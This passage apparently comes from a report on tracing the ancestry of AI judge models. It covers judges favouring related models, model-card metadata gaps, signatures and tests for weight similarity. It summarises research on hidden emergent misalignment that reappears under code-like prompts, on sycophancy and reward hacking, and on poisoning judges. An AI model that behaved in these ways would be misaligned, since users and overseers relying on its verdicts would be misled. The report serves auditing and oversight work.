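Much of the preference seems to come from style. In a follow-up test, rewriting answers to remove their stylistic features cut the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers when asked, so a user can't detect the problem by asking the judge. The preference also depended on the type of training, with an average score of only 5.2% for students trained on the teachers' verdicts about pairs of answers rather than on answers the teachers had written.

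### Sharing mistakes

A judge can grade related models too highly even if it doesn't favor their style, because they may share its mistakes. If a judge and a candidate would both name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the judge will mark the candidate's wrong answer as correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of this overlap called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so CAPA measures agreement beyond what their accuracy would predict. It also distinguishes models that choose the same wrong answer from models that choose different ones.

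CAPA uses the probabilities that two models assign to the options in multiple-choice questions. Observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. Expected agreement, $c_{exp}$, is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and every question has $m$ options, then

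$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}.$$

For example, if two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 and there are four options, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they actually agree 64% of the time, CAPA is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

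To see whether this overlap affects grades, Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions twice, first as multiple choice and then as free response. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and CAPA. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

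Much of the 0.84 correlation reflects accuracy, because better models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to capable judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained statistically significant for each. Similarity accounts for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The control uses multiple-choice accuracy, which may not fully capture how good the free-text answers were. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

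CAPA measures behaviour, so a high value is not evidence of common ancestry. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes even when they come from different developers. Ancestry still makes a difference, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture.

Shared mistakes also reduce the value of using several judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. This makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, by the standard formula $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation. Ignoring the correlation made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper analysis found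 no significant difference.

### Whether merging dilutes a defect

A merged model does not reliably inherit a parent's defect in proportion to that parent's share of the weights. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on misalignment as well as expertise. Including safety data when optimizing the merge helped. Newer experiments suggest that inheritance depends heavily on whether the other parent has the same defect.

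In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied low-rank adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Such narrow training can cause a model to misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Merging a medical adapter with a financial one kept 83% to 96% of this broad misbehaviour at every proportion they tested. An equal merge with a harmless adapter kept only about 1%.

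The narrow behaviour was harder to dilute. In a Qwen merge with 40% harmless adapter, only 10% of the broad misbehaviour remained, but 37% of the bad medical advice did. Someone who tested this merge only with general questions might wrongly conclude that it was nearly harmless. The merging method also mattered. With 10% harmless adapter, a plain weighted merge kept 85% of the broad misbehaviour and TIES kept 48%, though TIES also removed more of the behaviour the adapter was trained for.

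These experiments measured harmful advice rather than biased grading, and used merged adapters rather than merged whole models. If the pattern carries over to judges, merging should do little to reduce biases from pretraining, because the merged models usually share a base and would all have those biases. A defect in only one of the models is more likely to fade. In the hypothetical judge J, for example, only U had learned to copy the commercial model T's mistakes. But U was trained specifically to reproduce T's verdicts, and Zhou and Rodolà found that trained behaviour fades more slowly than its side effects.

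Merging can dilute good traits in the same way. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merges of instruction-tuned models with their own base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to around the base model's level. Merging can also fail to reproduce a skill that comes from joint training. Zhou and Rodolà examined models that read another model's internal activity. One trained on two tasks together identified a concealed word 23.7% of the time, while no merge of two single-task models exceeded 12.6%. But merging beat joint training for grading in Prometheus 2, so a judge's maker can't assume either outcome.

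Someone can also bias an open judge deliberately by corrupting its tuning data, as *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed. In that study, merging reduced the effect.

### What survives later fine-tuning

Later training can hide a defect without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the insecure code data, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total.

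The difference was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single training run. When 20% of the data was insecure code, the rate was 22.3% with the Python format and below 0.4% without it. A judge whose ancestor was trained on a small amount of bad data might therefore behave well except on inputs that resemble that data.

The order of training also matters. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports experiments that repeatedly made Llama 3.1 unsafe and then safe again. Training on the same dataset with the preferred and rejected answers swapped did not return the model to its earlier state. Two judges trained on the same datasets could therefore behave differently if the order of training differed.

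Estimates of how long a defect lasts may depend on details of formatting that no model card would mention. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples initially seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers standardized superficial features of the training text while keeping its meaning, they could misalign and realign the model repeatedly.

Training can also change a defect it doesn't target, for better or worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers made models misaligned and then trained them to be more consistent. Some methods reduced reward hacking, meaning exploitation of flaws in a task's scoring, in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, which would be a serious problem in a judge that sees the user's opinion.

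Good traits can persist as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers trained models to give bad health advice. A model previously rewarded for beneficial traits lost 0.08 on a broad misalignment test, while the version without that earlier training lost 0.36. Both still became worse at health tasks. An ancestor's careful training can thus partly protect its descendants from later harmful fine-tuning.

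### Whether testing makes ancestry irrelevant

Someone might object that a judge's ancestry doesn't matter if the judge performs well in tests, because users care about verdicts and tests measure them directly.

Testing can reveal many of a judge's defects without any knowledge of its ancestry. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Testing with human-labelled examples can also reveal low accuracy or a preference for long answers. When test results conflict with what a judge's ancestry suggests, the test results are better evidence. Good results for a parent are also a poor substitute for testing its descendant, because a merge can behave very differently from either of the models it combines, as Zhou and Rodolà showed.

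Knowing a judge's ancestry is most useful for deciding what to test. Favouritism depends on both the judge and the candidate, so a benchmark without any of the judge's relatives can't detect it. When Li and colleagues looked for ways to correct GPT-4's bias, they chose human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. They could select these comparisons because Vicuna's link to GPT-4 was public.

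Testing a judge against a related model's grades can also hide the judge's errors. If the reference grades come from the judge's teacher, as in the Prometheus 2 grading benchmarks that used GPT-4's grades, a mistake the judge shares with its teacher counts as a correct verdict. A user who knows about the relationship can get reference grades from people or from a less closely related model.

Rare defects are another reason to look into a judge's history. If a judge gives misaligned answers to 0.41% of prompts in the right format, a tester needs about 730 of those prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. At a tenth of that rate, roughly what Dubiński and colleagues saw without the Python format, the tester needs over 7,000. A tester who knew that an ancestor was trained on insecure code would have reason to try code-like prompts first.

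Ancestry is less helpful for choosing a panel of judges. Models from different developers can make the same mistakes, so Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors directly on a small set of trusted examples.

The team using J would benefit most from knowing that U learned from T's verdicts. They could then have people grade a sample of answers from their T-based chatbot and from unrelated chatbots, and check whether J scores only the T-based chatbot's answers higher than people do. J's card names only B, so it gives them no reason to run this test.

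## What repositories and published documents record

J's card names only B because J's maker wrote nothing else there. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, most of what users can learn about a model's parents comes from a short entry like this one. Developers sometimes disclose much more in technical reports and training code. Signatures and other cryptographic tools can show that nobody has altered a record, but they can't show that the record is true.

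### The base_model field

A model card on Hugging Face is a text file that can begin with a block of machine-readable entries. One of these, `base_model`, is for the model's parent. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a page of the site's documentation, uploaders can name one model there or, for a merge, list several. A complete entry for J would look like this:

```yaml
base_model:
- example/P
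- example/U
```

The site then automatically classifies the relationship as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized copy, though the uploader can override this. The entry can't record the proportions of a merge. None of the four types covers distillation, so U's maker had no proper way to list T in it. The entry also identifies the parent only by its repository name, and the files in a repository can change.

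The site turns each of these entries into a tag that links a model to its parent, and anyone can collect the tags to build family trees of models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this for a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One of their trees starts from IBM's granite-3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, of which 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own. A merge has more than one parent, so a family that includes merges is a network rather than a strict tree.

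Each link in the tree depends on one uploader's entry, so a single mistake can misplace a whole branch. Suppose J is derived from P, which is derived from B. If J's entry names only B, the tree shows J as P's sibling instead of its child. Any model later fine-tuned from J will also be misplaced, even if its uploader correctly names J as the parent.

Uploaders can fill in the field through a form, by editing the card, or with software, and many software libraries add some metadata automatically. Uploaders can also leave it blank, since a card is not required to publish a model, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. In its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face asks publishers to link quantized copies to the original, and its staff members also suggest missing entries. In *Add base_model metadata*, davanstrien proposed an entry that the model's owner accepted, and in *Add metadata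 and improve model card*, nielsr offered to add the parent and licence to another card. After a similar request from julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, bartowski, who publishes quantized models, promised to include the field from then on.

The documentation doesn't describe any check of the child's weights against those of the named parent. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), who built a tool for such comparisons, call the field that names the parent optional and unverified. An uploader could apparently name a respected model that contributed nothing to the child.

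Most language models on the site come with a configuration file, which may still contain, by accident, the name of the model that the training program loaded. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot, which contains the name "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", presumably the chatbot's parent. Such an entry is easy to edit, and it may hold only the name of a folder on the maker's own computer.

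### How many models name a parent

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face had a documented parent when the site held over 1.5 million models. Records of training data are also sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) used metadata from August 2025 to examine 152,246 models, made up of those with at least one user "like" and their documented ancestors. Only 39,942 of these, about 26%, could be linked to a training dataset, even counting datasets listed for their ancestors.

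The figure for parents somewhat overstates the problem, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to name. Both studies also cover every kind of model, including image generators and speech recognizers, so the shares for judges alone could be different.

The best-known figure comes from Horwitz and colleagues, who wrote that over 60% of models have no documentation at all. Bin Adil and Aamir cite it incorrectly as the share that document no parentage. Elsewhere in the same paper, Horwitz and colleagues give the share without a model card as "over 50%". Both of their numbers look too high, since Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, and *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that just over 31% lacked one in March 2025.

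The 60% figure probably comes from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which Horwitz and colleagues cite for it. Of the more than 800,000 models in that study, about 36% had no card, and the researchers used Llama 3 to read the cards of the rest. About 60% of all the models had either no card or a card with no useful information about the model's origin. So 60% is a fair estimate of how many models had no usable record of their ancestry in 2024, but many of those models did have a card.

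The same researchers also checked whether the informative cards named the right ancestor. The cards often named the model at the root of the family tree and left out the direct parent, as J's card does. After reading 500 randomly chosen cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent. That would be at most about 165,000 models, or one in five of the total. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the parent listed on a judge's card may not have been its immediate starting point.

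Even when a model's parent is known, the method used to derive the model from it may not be. Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half lacked an entry for the method, such as fine-tuning or merging. They trained classifiers to predict the missing labels from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. This roughly quadrupled the number of lineage chains with a known method at each step, from 31,795 to 131,788. (The paper's abstract gives the expansion as 75.9%, which is the new chains' share of the final total.) Many merges that had looked isolated turned out to belong to longer sequences. The new labels are predictions, though, and users should not treat them as labels supplied by the models' makers.

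Disclosure of training data has been getting worse, at least for popular models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that account for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators looked up details that Hugging Face's metadata often lacked. Models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available received 79.3% of downloads in the period up to 2022, but 39.8% in 2025. The share going to models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

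Small text-classification models dominated downloads in the early years, and the growing popularity of large generative models may explain part of this change. The study measured data disclosure, not parentage, so a model could count as undisclosed even if its card named the right parent. Still, someone building a judge is less likely than a few years ago to find out what data its parent was trained on.

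### Missing, incomplete and false records

A wrong `base_model` entry calls for a different response from an empty one, because it can lead a tester to stop looking for the model's ancestry too early or to check for favouritism towards the wrong family of models. An empty field leaves the ancestry unknown, and most uploaders who leave it empty probably just didn't bother to fill it in.

Bin Adil and Aamir built this distinction into their tool. It raises a warning only if the uploader has named a parent and the weights contradict that claim with high confidence. It never counts a missing tag as an inconsistency. For the same reason, they tested the tool against technical reports and release notes from the organizations that trained the models, rather than against the tags.

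Some claims about origin have been false. Bin Adil and Aamir note that Llama3-V, a 2024 project whose name suggests descent from Meta's Llama 3, was substantially copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In the same year, the makers of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but outsiders compared the weights and found that they did not support the claims. Publishers can also correct a record after release, as the publisher of the open-weight model Rio 3.5 did with its model card.

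KT's card for its Korean classifier is accurate but incomplete. Such records may be harder to notice than empty or false ones, because comparing the model's weights with the named ancestor's would probably confirm the entry.

Metadata alone is not enough to determine how often the named parent is wrong, since that requires independent evidence about each model. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tunes tend to carry more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms, which hints at contradictions in the records. An uploader who gets the parent's licence wrong may have been careless with other entries too.

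Chang and colleagues use a stricter standard for their own labels. They accept that one model descends from another only if official documentation names both the parent and the method, someone has verified the checkpoints, or an authoritative third party has analysed the case. A suggestive model name is not enough. They also do not treat a lack of documented influence as evidence of independence, so they do not assume that Google's and Meta's models are free of Qwen influence.

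### Tracing what the documents disclose

A card is usually only one of several public documents about a model, and the others may contain much more. Adhikesaven and colleagues built a system called ModSleuth to find out how much a reader could learn from all of them together. It uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and works as follows:

1. It collects the official documents for a release, including technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and announcements.
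2. It records every model and dataset they mention, and tries to work out exactly which one each name refers to. A paper might mention "Olmo 3 32B" where the code names a specific checkpoint. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, ModSleuth keeps the vaguer identity.
3. It links each upstream model or dataset to whatever it helped to produce, with a description of its role and the passages that support the link. It rejects links without evidence, and sends conflicts between documents to a separate review.
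4. It repeats the process for each upstream model and dataset it has found.

The last step matters because a developer who uses someone else's filter rarely documents how that filter was made. For example, the card for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, lists a mathematics dataset called FineMath. FineMath's card describes a classifier used to select its web pages, and according to the classifier's card, it was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama's ratings therefore influenced the choice of SmolLM3's training text, although SmolLM3's card doesn't mention Llama as a source.

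Adhikesaven and colleagues applied the system to four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, SmolLM3 and DR Tulu, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. They found 1,654 verified links upstream of the four, including links between distant ancestors.

| What the upstream model or dataset contributed | Verified links |
|---|---|
| Served as training data | 813 |
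| Generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data | 350 |
| Supplied weights | 28 |
| Helped developers evaluate models or compare designs | 360 |
| Supplied a method that developers copied | 103 |

Only 1.7% of the links are weight ancestry, which the `base_model` field is meant to record. In most of the 350 data-processing links, another model processed the data, but a few of the links come from datasets, for instance where developers removed training examples that overlapped with a benchmark.

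Two of the findings concern the judges used to train Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super. The Olmo 3 paper names Qwen3-32B as a judge, but only the training scripts show which prompts it graded. ModSleuth also found that Qwen3-32B had written some of the answers in Olmo 3's preference data, so Olmo 3 learned from Qwen's writing as well as its judgments. A family tree based on weights would not show these links, but a team that used a Qwen judge to grade Olmo 3 would have good reason to worry about the preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured.

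The description of the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super lists Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 as its parent, and NVIDIA's own HelpSteer3 and parts of a public collection of human votes from Chatbot Arena as the main sources of its preference data. Public documents therefore identify this judge's parent but give only partial information about its data.

Judges also influence models by selecting their training data. The developers of SmolLM2, an earlier model in the same series as SmolLM3, filtered some of its training conversations with a reward model derived from Llama 3. ModSleuth found this by tracing the data pipeline, since it isn't in the final model's card.

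Most of the 9,112 links in the full network, which includes relatives that are not upstream of the four releases, could not have been found from model cards alone. About 60% of the links rested on a single source of another type, mainly technical reports or training code. Cards were the only source for 7.3%, and the other 33.1% had support from more than one type of document. A team that reads only a judge's card, even a good one, would probably miss much of the judge's ancestry.

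### Why the network is a lower bound

ModSleuth relies on official sources, so if a developer filtered data with a private model and never mentioned it, the link is missing. The four releases were chosen for their extensive documentation, and more links are likely to be missing for models with less documentation. A model may have few recorded links because its developer disclosed little, so Adhikesaven and colleagues warn against comparing models by the number of links.

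ModSleuth may also miss links that the documents contain. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to measure this by building a complete network by hand, but gave up after experts had spent many hours on a single model without finishing. In the fairest comparison, ModSleuth found 1,060 verified links, while the best general-purpose system, GPT-5.5 Pro, found 314. Nobody knows what fraction of all the links either system found.

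Some of the links could be wrong, which would make the count too high. "Verified" means that a Claude model read the cited evidence, looked for corroboration and judged that it supported the link. Claude Code had extracted the links, and Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge that the two could share biases. The evidence for some links is also indirect. For example, the researchers trace DR Tulu to Claude Sonnet 3.7 because DR Tulu used data from a tool whose code calls that model by default, but whoever generated the data could have changed the setting.

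Even so, the method is probably the best way to learn about influences that leave no trace in the weights. In several cases the developers had not known about the links. For the hypothetical judge J, however, it would reveal very little. J's card would lead to B, but B's documents would not lead to P, U or T.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different string, and with a secure hash function nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. If a downloaded judge's hash matches the one its maker published, the user has the maker's exact file.

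Checking a file against a published hash doesn't require trusting the maker's description of the file's contents, because the hash contains no such description. The user has to trust the source of the hash, since an attacker who can replace the file on a website may be able to replace the hash too. Anyone can compute a hash years after release, but it will identify only the file as it exists at that time.

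Hashes would make records of parentage more precise. If J's card listed the hashes of P and U, nobody could confuse them with later versions under the same names. But hashes can't reveal an unrecorded relationship, because a fine-tune's hash doesn't resemble its parent's.

### Signatures

A digital signature ties a hash to an identity. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, computes a hash of the file and signs it. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore then adds the signature to a public log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the log records who signed a file but not which website distributed it.

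OpenSSF Model Signing is a signing method for AI models that covers every file in a model's folder. NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalogue this way. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators who download models still have to set up the signature check themselves, and the signature doesn't protect them unless they do.

A valid signature proves that someone who controls a particular identity approved these exact files. It doesn't prove that the files' claims are true. If KT had signed its Korean classifier and the model card, the signature would prove that KT approved the card, but the card would still omit Llama Guard 3. A publisher can also sign an old model at any time, and the signature can't show what happened to the model before then.

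Signatures also don't carry over to modified copies, a serious limitation because so many people use such copies. Longpre and colleagues found that three organizations that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. If one of them signs a 4-bit copy of a judge, the signature proves who made the copy but not that it came from the judge named on the model card.

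In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether users could check this themselves. Quantization involves no training, so someone with the original weights and the same settings should be able to repeat it and get an identical file. They looked at the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF models in August 2026. Of these, 198 contained a usable file, and 148 of those had the necessary inputs publicly available. None recorded the full software environment that had produced the copy, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it.

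Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on standard PC processors. One setting controlled whether the program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which makes tiny differences that can change the stored weights. The other, needed only for some models, set the precision of each part of the model.

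A successful match of this kind is stronger evidence than a signature, because the user no longer has to trust whoever made the copy. Merges could allow the same kind of check, since they don't involve training either. Someone with the two judges that were merged to make Prometheus 2 could run both of the recipes that its paper seems to describe and see which one reproduces the released weights. The check requires the complete recipe and all the inputs, so it is impossible for J now that U is gone. It also confirms only the last step, so it can't show whether the original judge learned from bad labels, which would affect a perfect copy too.

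### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of everything that went into a product. Software companies use them, for example, to find which of their programs contain a faulty component. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI that can list models, datasets and the relationships between them. A good bill of materials for J would list P at 60% and U at 40%, with their hashes, and identify T as the source of U's training labels. A program could then warn the customer-service team that its judge had learned from the model behind its chatbot.

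The entries in such a list are unproven claims, and a signature proves only who made them. For some entries, a hash lets a user check that they have the listed file, but not that the maker used it. Liu and Tsai examined a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, for recording a model's history. The draft covers the hashes of the original weights, the quantized copy and the quantization program. Neither it nor the other specifications they examined require a record of the calibration data, which can affect the result of quantization.

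A model's maker or an outsider can write a bill of materials after release. Ajibode and colleagues hope to generate much of the content automatically from the model's files. This would fill many gaps, but the bill should keep predictions separate from the maker's statements, or readers may later mistake a plausible guess for a record.

The main obstacle is that information is often missing. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from models' metadata and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on Hugging Face. They also found that details are lost as work passes from one developer to the next. Even when a dataset had complete licence documents, only 27.6% of the models trained on it kept the required notice. If developers drop notices that a licence requires, they will probably drop voluntary details about training too.

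Researchers disagree on whether stricter rules would help. Chang and colleagues suggest that buyers could demand a bill of materials and combine it with technical checks in proportion to the risk. Horwitz and colleagues think that compulsory documentation is "doomed to fail". They compare it to comments in computer code, which everyone recommends but few people write, and add that new rules would do nothing for the millions of undocumented models that already exist. Their view may be too pessimistic for judges, since a company that buys a safety classifier has more leverage than someone who downloads a hobbyist's merge.

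### Verifiable training transcripts

A verifiable training transcript would let an outsider repeat parts of the training. The developer would save the starting weights, the code and settings, the random seeds, the data in the order the model saw them, and a checkpoint at regular intervals. Publishing hashes of all these during training would make it harder to invent a different history later. A verifier could then pick two checkpoints, rerun the training between them, and see whether it leads to the second one.

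Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original training, so a verifier would normally check a sample. Suppose a transcript has $N$ stretches, of which $m$ are false, and the verifier reruns $k$ of them at random. The chance of missing every false stretch is about

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^m.$$

With 1,000 stretches, 10 of them false, the verifier has to rerun about 260 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, it has to rerun 950. Liu and Tsai derive a similar rule for spot-checks on quantized files. A single false stretch is a particular problem for judges, because a training step as short as the one with 256 human labels could fit inside it. A sensible verifier would always rerun the final stretches, where judge-specific training usually happens.

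Even when the developer is honest, a rerun may also give slightly different results, because different hardware and software round numbers differently. The verifier has to allow for this, and a dishonest developer could hide small changes within the allowance. Even for quantization, which is far simpler than training, Liu and Tsai found that normal variation could conceal tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights. A carefully targeted change could escape their statistical test.

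If the reruns match, a transcript is much better evidence than a card or a signature, because it shows that the recorded data and objective lead from one set of weights to the next. This would resolve the questions about operations and objectives that a `base_model` entry leaves open. The user would still rely on the developer's word, or on another transcript, for the history of the starting weights.

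A developer who didn't keep the data, code and checkpoints can't add a convincing transcript after release. Even open projects can lose the exact data. ModSleuth found that the public data for reproducing one Olmo 3 model had changed after training, when someone replaced the text of certain documents with "[REMOVED]". The change may have been proper, but anyone who reruns that part of the training will now get a different result.

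A transcript also can't show where the data came from. If U's maker had kept one, a verifier could confirm that U learned to reproduce a particular file of verdicts. But if the file were labelled as the work of human experts, the verifier couldn't check that label by rerunning the training, which would produce identical weights whether the experts or T had written the verdicts.

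## Testing whether two models descend from the same weights

Most judges have no training transcript to check, but anyone who downloads an open-weight judge has its weights, which contain evidence of where they came from. Since 2023, researchers have published several tests that compare two models' weights to find out whether they share ancestry. The best of these tests make very few mistakes on ordinary fine-tunes, which include most open judges.

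### Why shared ancestry leaves a trace

The simplest way to compare two weight matrices is to write each one out as a vector and compute the cosine of the angle between them, which SLERP also uses. Identical matrices score 1. Pretraining starts from random numbers, and two independent random vectors of $n$ numbers score close to 0, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A single matrix in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model can have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, which gives a typical deviation of about 0.0002.

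Training two models on the same text doesn't make their weights similar, partly because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, checked this by training two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training, the last after 18 billion tokens, and none of their tests consistently indicated that the two were related.

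Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. If the change is $r$ times as long as the original weight vector and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine between parent and child is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. A change of 10% gives 0.995, and a change as large as the original weights still gives 0.71, about 3,000 times the typical chance value. Rounding errors from quantization have a similar effect, so a quantized copy should still resemble the original.

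### Comparing the weights directly

Zeng, Wang and colleagues proposed an early test for language models in *HuRef*, first released in December 2023. *HuRef* reports that once pretraining has converged, the direction of a model's weight vector hardly changes during continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of ordinary text), supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The basic version of the test joins the corresponding matrices of each model into one vector and computes the cosine between the two vectors.

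Continued pretraining can greatly reduce the cosine similarity between a model and its ancestor. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured a plain cosine similarity of 0.999 between Llama-2-7B and the chatbot Vicuna, but only 0.505 between Llama-2-7B and Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through hundreds of billions of tokens of extra training.

Plain cosine also has a more serious weakness, which is that some changes to a model's weights defeat direct comparison while leaving its outputs the same. HuRef therefore has a second version that uses products of matrices the model applies together. These products can stay the same when the individual matrices change, just as doubling one number and halving another leaves their product unchanged. According to *AttnDiff* (2026), which reimplemented both versions, the second combines a model's projection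 matrices with its token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word fragments. It then standardizes the rows of the resulting tables and computes the cosine between the two models' tables. Zhu and colleagues later found changes of this kind that defeat the second version too, and researchers have designed most newer tests with such changes in mind.

### Patterns across layers

Some tests reduce each layer to a short summary and compare how the summaries change from the first layer to the last. The simplest comes from Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. It uses the attention matrices, which control how a model moves information between words. Each layer has four: query, key, value and output. For each matrix type $M$ and layer $\ell$, the test computes the standard deviation $\sigma_\ell^M$ of all the weights in the matrix. A 32-layer model therefore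 has four sequences of 32 numbers. The test standardizes each sequence and correlates it with the other model's:

$$\rho^M = \mathrm{corr}\big((\sigma_1^M,\ldots,\sigma_L^M)_A,\ (\sigma_1^M,\ldots,\sigma_L^M)_B\big).$$

The similarity score is the average of the four correlations. If the models have different numbers of layers, the test stretches the shorter sequence to match the longer one.

This method takes very little computation, but it replaces millions of weights with a single number, so unrelated models can look alike if, for example, the weights of both become more spread out in later layers. Yoon and colleagues compared 12 models and found that most correlations between different models were between 0.3 and 0.7, and those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. They give no error rates and warn that the method may not work for models with fewer than a billion parameters.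 Their best-known result, a match between a Huawei model and a Qwen model, is disputed.

GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer*, keeps more information about each layer. It multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix and the value matrix by the output matrix, then computes the singular values of both products. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. GhostSpec keeps the largest values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and computes the mean squared difference between the two models' values. If one model has extra layers, the method finds the best way to line up the rest. It then converts the average difference into a score, using a formula that gives a perfect match about 0.976.

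Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The main version had an F1 score of 0.987, which corresponds to one misclassified pair. A simpler version that correlates trends across layers scored 0.973, which corresponds to two. The researchers chose each version's threshold to maximize its score on these same pairs, so the error rates on new models could be higher.

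Llemma scored 0.953 on the main version, much closer to the maximum than its plain cosine was. A copy of Llama 2 that was retrained after 70% of its weights were pruned (set to zero) scored 0.965. Two merged models scored 0.976, as high as an unmodified copy. The researchers also applied their thresholds to 12 new pairs based on Qwen models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, and classified all 12 correctly. In one very close case, the unrelated model MiniMA-3B scored 0.6097 on the simpler version, just below the threshold of 0.61.

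### Aligning the weights first

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, work out how two models' internal dimensions correspond before they compare the weights. The test has four steps:

1. It takes the embeddings of all the tokens that appear in both models' vocabularies.
2. It matches each embedding dimension in one model to a dimension in the other, choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. It also checks whether the signs of any dimensions are reversed.
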